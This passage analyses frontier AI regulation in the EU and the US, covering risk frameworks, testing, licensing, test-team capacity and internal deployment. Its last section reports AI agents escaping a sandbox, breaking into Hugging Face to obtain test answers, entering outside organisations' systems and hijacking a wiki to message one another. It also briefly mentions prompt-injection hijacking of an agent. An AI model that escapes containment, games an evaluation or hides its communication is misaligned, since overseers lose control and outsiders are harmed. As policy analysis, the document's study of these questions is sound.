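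**Reporting to the AI Office.** By the time it releases a model, the company normally sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report also includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months. The company has to publish only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

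### Power concentration in the Code

The chapter mentions concentration of power once, in an appendix. It is one of many examples, along with risks to the environment and to "non-human welfare", that signatories must draw upon when they list possible systemic risks. A company must therefore consider the subject, but it decides for itself whether the risk meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. If it concludes that its model poses no such risk, it has nothing more to do. Otherwise, it must analyse the risk and find it acceptable before going ahead. It can use looser criteria where measurable tiers don't suit the risk, an option the Code rules out for the four listed risks.

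The listed risks cover only part of the problem. Harmful manipulation would include a politician using a model to sway an election. But loss of control means that people can't direct the model, so it may not cover a model with a secret loyalty, which may follow one person's directions perfectly.

The chapter's security rules help a little more. They treat senior managers as possible insider threats, and require companies to limit access to the weights and check training data for signs of tampering. These measures would make it harder for an executive to plant a secret loyalty unnoticed, although the people who carry out the checks may work for that executive.

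The American laws do less. Both define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A gradual takeover of power might never produce such an incident. Both laws also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer does not have to assess what a president could lawfully do with its model.

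### Help with a cyberattack under each law

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. A criminal gang could use it to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

If the developer has signed the Code, it must assess this risk because cyber offence is on the list. It would write a scenario about the gang, then test the model with the hacking tools such a gang would have. It might define one tier as finding flaws in small programs and the next as breaking into a well-defended network. If the model reached the higher tier, the developer might block certain requests and offer the full version only to vetted security firms. It would then have to test whether determined users could get round these safeguards and explain in its Model Report why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

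In California, the developer may have no duty to assess the gang's use of the model. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" only with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If gang members direct the attack themselves and use the model to write the code, the risk falls outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. New York uses the same definition and adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

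| | EU, for a signatory | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does help to a human hacker count? | Yes | No | No |
| Does an attack by an unsupervised model count? | Yes | Yes, if it could cause enough harm | Yes, if it could cause enough harm |
| What must the developer do about a risk that counts? | Test for it and add safeguards until it finds the risk acceptable | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework |
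| What does it send to the regulator? | Its full framework and Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use, and a statement about its ownership |
| What does it publish? | Summaries, where necessary | Its framework, with redactions, and summaries of its assessments | Its framework, with redactions, and summaries of its assessments |

The European regulator sees much more information about developers than American regulators do, but the public may see more in the United States than in Europe. For example, a hospital's security team could learn how a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release by reading the framework that the developer publishes under California law.

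Many companies include cyberattacks by human hackers in their frameworks, even though SB 53's definition of risk doesn't cover them. But a company that failed to follow that part of its framework could argue that SB 53 gives the state no power over a risk outside the definition.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The company sets the acceptance criteria in all three places, so two developers with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions about the hospital gang. One might require extra safeguards as soon as a model can find flaws in ordinary business software, while the other might wait until a model can take over a well-defended network without help. The second developer could release its model earlier and with fewer restrictions, and so would take customers from the more careful one.

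There is a case for letting companies choose. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a test score into a probability of harm, and a number officials set today could soon be as outdated as a compute threshold. Developers also know their own models best. The Code describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and leaves room for companies that can get equal or better results more efficiently. A developer might find a way to block help with biological weapons without also blocking ordinary medical research, but it would have little reason to look for one if a rule prescribed a particular filter.

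The main criticism is that companies judge their own compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code lets providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art", which invites different interpretations and makes enforcement harder. The Code also defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as best. "State of the art" is a stricter standard because it includes the forefront of research, so the AI Office could point to a better method from a university. Gardhouse and colleagues also report concerns that several leading American developers had privileged access to the drafting process and too much influence over the final text.

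*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds similar discretion elsewhere. EU providers decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment, and neither American law provides for independent verification of what companies report.

This discretion is more dangerous in the United States than in the EU. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act itself, so the AI Office can reject a signatory's criteria as too lenient. SB 53 sets no minimum for the criteria, so a large developer could comply with the law by publishing a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities and keeping to it.

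But the AI Office can only challenge weak criteria if it has people who understand them. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit alone. The Office also receives reports from all the signatories, which no single company does, so it can see whose tiers are the most lenient and ask that company to justify them.

It would be better for regulators to set a few minimum criteria for the gravest misuse risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for companies to choose the tests and safeguards. A careless developer could then no longer gain an advantage by choosing a more lenient threshold. Regulators would have to update the criteria often and would get some wrong, but they could correct their mistakes in public.

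### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Euronews (2025). Gardhouse and colleagues later counted 24. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic and many smaller firms. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its lead drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed and are following the Code.

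Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path", Euronews reported. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list of signatories. All these companies must still comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market, but the AI Office has to assess each company's alternative way of complying.

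Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines if they signed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI's partial signature suggests that for some critics the safety duties were not the main obstacle, perhaps because companies have so much freedom in how they meet them.

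### Duties for models and the behaviour of agents

The Code's duties apply to models, but people increasingly use models in AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little human oversight. An agent's risks depend on its tools and permissions as well as on the model. For example, an agent with internet access and stolen passwords might carry out an attack on a hospital that a text-only model could merely describe.

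Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misuse. Criminals and spies can run their own agents. For instance, a group probably backed by the Chinese state reportedly used agents based on Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. Attackers can also hijack someone else's agent. In one example, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

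Many safeguards work best when a user makes a single harmful request. The hospital gang could have its agent map a network, list the software on it and write a script to test one program for flaws. Each task looks like ordinary security work, so a filter that checks them one at a time may let them all through. Gardhouse and colleagues consider limits on access more promising because they can keep the most capable agents away from criminals. However, these limits don't control what an agent does once someone has access to it.

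The Code takes some account of agents. Developers must test a model with the kinds of tools they expect it to have, and reassess it if new tools materially change the risk. They must also monitor the model inside their own products. These requirements work reasonably well when the model's developer also builds the agent.

This approach works less well when another company builds the agent. The developer of the model can't foresee every combination of tools, and the company that builds the agent may not know enough about the model's weaknesses. The makers of the tools often fall outside the Act's main categories. The Code mentions safeguards made for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but only as examples. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code doesn't discuss emergency stops for agents.

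One proposal is for regulators to rely less on one-off reports and more on continuous information about how agents behave in use. This could reveal an attack whose individual steps all look harmless. But it could also mean collecting records of what ordinary customers do with their agents, which a government could use to watch its critics.

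## Testing and approving models before release

Under the EU's Code and the American state laws, developers judge their own models. Governments can also test a model themselves, or have outsiders test it, before the public gets access. The value of such tests depends on whether the developer has to hand over the model and whether a bad result can stop the release.

### From voluntary tests to licences

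Voluntary testing is the weakest option. A developer gives a government laboratory access to a model weeks before launch, and the testers try to make it do dangerous things, such as break into a practice network. The government learns what the model can do, and may be able to warn hospitals or banks before attackers get the same ability. But it sees only the models that companies choose to share, and it has no power to delay or stop a release, whatever the tests find.

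A law can require testing without letting the government block a release, which gives the government results for every model the law covers. The U.S. bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* takes roughly this form, and its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Developers of high-compute models would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme, according to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity. If they deployed a model without doing so, they would pay at least $1 million a day.

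Under such a law, a developer could take part in the testing programme, do badly and release the model anyway. Officials would at least know about the danger beforehand, and the test report could hurt the company in a later lawsuit. A rich company could also skip the programme and pay the penalty, which is about $30 million a month at the minimum rate. It may accept that to launch ahead of a rival.

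When officials have the power to block a release, it goes ahead unless they object. They have to find the danger, document it and act before the launch date, and they may have to defend the decision in court. A developer can still release the model if the testers run out of time or miss something, or if a judge overturns the order. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine such a power with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm.

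Blocking a model after its release is still useful if the developer can withdraw it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). That would work for hosted models but not for models whose weights are openly available.

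Requiring a licence is the strongest option. Nobody may release a covered model until the government approves it, so a late decision delays the release instead of letting it through. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so officials don't have to prove by a set date that it is dangerous. A developer could still get round the requirement by keeping a model just outside the legal definition, or by altering an approved model in ways that don't trigger a new review. If the licence covers only release, it could also use an unapproved model internally.

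Licensing has drawbacks. It delays dangerous models but also useful ones, including those that security teams want for finding flaws before attackers do. It gives officials another way to put pressure on companies. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it has none, so customers may trust an approved model more than they should.

Support for licensing powerful AI models has risen and fallen. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licences, while governments were preparing for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The US government later became more worried about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Among the major AI powers, China comes closest to licensing, with security assessments for many AI services.

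The EU has no approval step for general-purpose models. A developer that has signed the Code normally sends the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. The AI Office can evaluate the model and demand changes after release. It gets the developer's test results without running the tests itself, but may be reading them when millions of people already have the model.

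### The American course in 2026

The United States began the year with voluntary testing. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements allow for evaluations before and after public release, as well as joint research. CAISI had a new director, Chris Fall, whose predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

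On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order telling several departments, including Defense and Commerce, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models before release. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", and that the order didn't make clear what would happen if the testers found a threat.

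The order sets the access period at "up to 30 days" before release. Read literally, this is a maximum, so a company that hands over a model a week before launch still counts as participating. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order also says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

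The administration had 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August it reviewed a draft framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but it did not plan to publish the result. Only companies that might take part would know the terms, which is a problem for small developers that are left out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and said that the most important technology in the world needed better than "secret, voluntary rules". A month earlier, OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times.

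Secret terms make it hard to tell what the testing achieves. If the framework defines what counts as failing a test, nobody outside can check whether a released model failed. It can make sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and a criminal could learn from them which abilities to look for. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on which models are eligible, how long testing takes or what follows from a bad result.

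Companies also had a strong reason to join the voluntary scheme after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In June, Forlini reported, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

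Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are an indirect way to stop a domestic launch, but they did stop one, which no agreement with CAISI could have done. The United States therefore already has something like a power to block releases, but the government has not published criteria for using it. That should worry both people who fear a dangerous release and people who fear political pressure on companies.

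### What the White House Accord binds companies to

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They agreed to four layers of oversight for frontier models, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the company's board.

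The super intelligence accord is not legally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the commitments as voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the pact creates no legal rules. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" and reports that legislation may come later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

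The Accord could still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission might act for deception against a company that advertised independent audits and didn't hold any. But that wouldn't stop a company from commissioning an audit, getting a very bad report and releasing its model anyway.

CAISI tests what a particular model can do, while an auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedures, for instance whether the right people signed off on a release and whether anyone could have taken the weights out of the company. A company may pass that kind of audit with a dangerous model if its procedures allow one.

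The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported the deadline on 4 December, with less than four weeks left. A company can meet it by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. The Accord creates no legal duty, so the administration would need some other power, perhaps export controls again, to punish a signatory that misses the deadline.

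### Three bills in Congress

Congress has also been moving towards stronger measures in the same months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which critics attacked for overriding state laws. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

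The July version set stricter requirements for large developers than for small ones, and its requirements included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that considered the bill unusually promising.

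Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte's formal backing. On the same day Beyer and two colleagues, the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, then released a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed with the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. As late as September, the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden those laws.

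| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can block? | The government, if it finds a model dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| What standard applies? | No binding federal safety standard | The conditions for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
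| What about internal use? | The July version allowed the government to suspend development | Approval applies to release | Evaluators test models before internal use too |

The MONITOR Act is the only proposal that amounts to a full licence. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the practical choice is whether the government's veto over releases has rules written into law. A veto with such rules is easier to defend, because a company refused approval can point to any rule the regulator ignored.

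Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government could block a model without first setting a standard for it to meet. This keeps the law from going out of date, but a developer can't tell in advance which test results would stop a launch. Officials may also hesitate to use a power they would have to justify from scratch each time. The SAFE AI Act's standards solve this problem if the regulator can write good ones and keep revising them.

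The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in other respects. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company whose model hacked a stranger's network would owe compensation even if nobody had told the model to do it. It would also let CAISI limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as enough for CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

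In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and promised civil penalties for violations. She also mentioned emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary that authority almost at once. Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

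The wait is likely to be longer than that. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, which would be fast, most of it would take effect in January 2029. Until then, the emergency power would be the only new protection, and officials would have to use it without the regular tests that could help them judge when it's needed.

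### Amodei's principles and two kinds of opponent

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's. The fourth principle would set speed limits to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. The fifth is to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

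Speed limits and pacing apply before release, while a company is still developing a model and there is nothing to license yet. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. The SAFE AI Act addresses many of the same issues through its evaluators and its limits on the growth of capabilities.

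Amodei also explains why a developer would want such rules. Anthropic's strategy has been a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good safety practice and others copy it because job candidates and customers start asking for it. In that spirit, Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards its own principles, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These steps make the proposal more credible, since the company is taking on some of the burden before anyone forces it to. They also mean that such a law would require less change from Anthropic than from its competitors.

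In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and dozens of other organisations had already argued against relying on companies' goodwill. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted independent audits that no company could refuse, and wanted models examined before internal as well as external deployment. They cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and accused AI companies of not being fully open about models that had escaped control before release.

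The letter and the essay agree on a good deal, including independent testing, but disagree on how much to rely on voluntary action in the meantime. A race to the top depends on precautions that outsiders can see, because a job candidate can't reward a company for a precaution that nobody has heard of. Outsiders can see little of what happens to a model in the months before release, so competition is weakest where the letter's signatories want compulsory inspections. Schiff made a similar point in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), praising the idea of independent monitors inside companies but insisting that a law should require them everywhere.

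Anthropic's own lobbying has drawn criticism. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Amodei's essay followed about six weeks later.

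Other critics oppose any compulsory approval. The June order took this position by ruling out licensing, and the White House presented its approach as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to the Biden administration's. The best argument against compulsory approval is that it delays defensive uses. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, each week of review is a week in which the hospital can't use it to find them before attackers do. This argument is strong for release to vetted security teams but much weaker for release to everyone, and a law can treat the two cases differently.

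### How many test teams a deadline needs

A right to test models is only as useful as the testers' capacity allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that one proposed testing requirement will bind only in proportion to CAISI's staff and tools.

The Institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Suppose each releases six new models or major upgrades a year, so the regulator receives 30 a year. Suppose also that one team needs 30 days to test a model, and that the developer may release it after 30 days unless the regulator objects. The number of releases and the length of a test are assumptions, but the 30-day deadline matches the longest access period in the June order.

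Testing 30 models a year for 30 days each takes 900 team-days, so about 2.5 models are under test on an average day (900 / 365). Three teams can cover that average but can still miss deadlines, because releases don't arrive evenly. A test takes the whole 30 days allowed, so it has to start on the day the model arrives. If all three teams are busy that day, the test will finish late.

Telephone engineers faced the same problem when they had to decide how many lines an exchange needed. If models arrive at random times, and the regulator lets a model go when no team is free, their formula gives the share that nobody tests:

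share missed = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ ÷ n!)

Here n is the number of teams, a is the average number of models that would be under test if none were missed (2.47 in this case), and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

| Test teams | Share of models missed | Models missed each year, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 15% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.8 |

The regulator needs six teams, twice as many as the simple average suggests, to miss fewer than one model a year. If releases doubled to 60, the same six teams would miss about 11. Real launches may also cluster more than random ones, because companies respond to each other's products. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google announced early government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July. If both models had launched on those dates with full 30-day reviews, the reviews would have overlapped for 18 days.

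Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is over $3 million for each of the 30 models, although CAISI has other work and Congress would still have to provide the money. Six teams of ten would need 60 specialists in fields such as hacking and microbiology, many of whom could earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

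Under a licence, a shortage of staff at the regulator delays models instead of letting them be released untested. With three teams and no deadline, every model would be tested, but the average wait for a free team would be nearly three weeks. With six teams, it would be a few hours. Companies would complain about a three-week queue and might help the regulator get a bigger budget. When a deadline lapses before a model is tested, the company is content and the public doesn't find out, so nobody presses for more staff.

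Private testers could add capacity faster than a government agency can hire, which is one reason to use independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts do. But if developers choose and pay their own testers, strict firms may lose business to lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that a private testing industry would have to start from scratch, and that government testing could be faster and more independent with only about five laboratories to cover.

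A sensible compromise would depend on whether the developer can undo the release. For a hosted model, a deadline is tolerable if the regulator can extend it once, for stated reasons, and can order the model withdrawn later. The most capable open-weight models should not be released until the regulator approves them, because the release cannot be undone if a test is missed. In both cases, the regulator should publish how many deadlines passed without a finished test, so that Congress can see when six teams are no longer enough.

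## Overseeing models that have not been released

A review before release begins only when a company wants to sell a model. By then its staff may have been using the model for months, and some models never go on sale. Lawmakers took the idea of regulating products when they are sold from product safety law, where it works for goods such as toasters because they can't harm customers while they are still in the factory. An AI model with internet access can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company.

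Kwon and Casper point out that a model in internal deployment is often less restricted than the public version. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. It may be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. An employee with the right permissions can change its instructions and use it for harmful ends, including gaining power. Customers, journalists and outside researchers, who find many of the faults in public models, never get to try it.

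### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules from 2025 address internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a bill. They found that the scope of the rules was unclear, that companies assessed their models too rarely for systems that keep changing, and that regulators could not see what companies were running.

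California and New York define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps to itself. But both states require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could have hundreds of engineers working with a model every day and still call it an experiment.

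The federal bill covers anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which arguably includes a company that only uses its model internally. Such a company would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill only forbids deploying a model without taking part in the testing programme, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that kept its model in-house could ignore the programme without breaking that ban.

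One solution is to base the duties on how a model is used, so that they could apply once a company relies on the model's work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria follow the risk closely, but the regulator would depend on the company to report them honestly. Kwon and Casper also mention a limit on the total compute used to run a model, which is easier to verify but is a weaker measure of danger. A regulator could use the compute figure to find heavily used models, and then ask the companies running them what the models do.

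A company can assess each version of a product before selling it, but an internal model may get new training data and a new tool in the same week, so an assessment can quickly go out of date. The Code leaves providers to judge which changes are material enough for a new assessment. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal risks and let the company choose which changes call for earlier disclosure. The federal bill relies on yearly updates to Congress.

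Small changes can add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a company treats an update as material if it raises the model's score on a hacking test by 10% over the previous version, and each weekly update raises the score by 3%. After a 13-week quarter, the score is 47% higher (1.03^13 ≈ 1.47), though no single update counted as material. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it assessed, the fourth update would trigger a new assessment.

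A regulator may need to know a model's training compute, abilities and uses to show that the law covers the model, but often can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. The federal bill has this problem because officials can request materials only from companies they know about. New York's register of large developers, which California lacks, shows officials which companies to ask but not which models those companies run internally.

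In Europe, a company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Office mainly receives the company's safety framework, so it may learn how the company intends to handle dangerous models but not that the company has one.

### The containment failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the company had turned off safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model got out through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

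The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced it publicly on 21 July. An internal team had already seen models reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

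The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

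In a third case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and were using it to pass messages to one another. The agents had written about 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

These were failures of containment rather than misuse, but a regulator would need the same powers to oversee both. To guard against a thief or a rogue employee, it would also need to know which unreleased models exist, who runs them without safeguards and what stops the models from reaching the internet.

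### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption for testing settles the matter. He says the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service. Küsters reaches a similar conclusion about incident reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, because Article 55 requires them from providers of models on the market, while the main model in the Hugging Face case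 was unreleased and the test was internal.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, took a middle position, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want jurisdiction, but it doesn't provide a legal basis. OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face did not supply the company with a model, so it is hard to see how the escape placed one on the market.

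The Commission has better arguments in the text. One is that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and the agents ended up attacking real systems. The companies can answer that they planned a sealed test and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was. But if that answer succeeds, a company with a badly built sandbox keeps an exemption it would lose by openly testing on the internet.

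Another argument relies on Article 3(11), which defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper think this can cover internal deployment in the EU. The heavier duties apply to models rather than systems, but Recital 97 connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service. A company usually has to build a model into a system, by adding tools and connecting it to other software, before its staff can use it.

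On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a system goes into service, and use inside the company counts as service. Article 2(6) would not help most developers either, since using AI to speed up work on commercial models is not purely scientific research. The reading is much stronger for a model that writes a company's software every day than for a prototype under test. It is weaker if the work takes place on computers in the United States, because the "own use" has to be in the EU.

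The Code is voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act, and it applies only to models that the Act already covers. For those models, signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The Code helps the Commission most where a company was developing a model for the European market and postponed its safety work until the launch.

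The Commission's case is strongest for models that were already products. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the version in the test was also on sale in the EU, Article 55's duties on incident reports and security applied to it. OpenAI could still argue that the research model did most of the damage. The case over Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 depends largely on whether each was on the market when it broke in.

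The Commission has not committed to any of these arguments. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption proved to cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

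Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. By 25 November, each company had received and answered two requests. The second asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the company had changed its risk assessments, according to Huang's *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (2026). A Commission spokesperson declined to publish the number of incidents.

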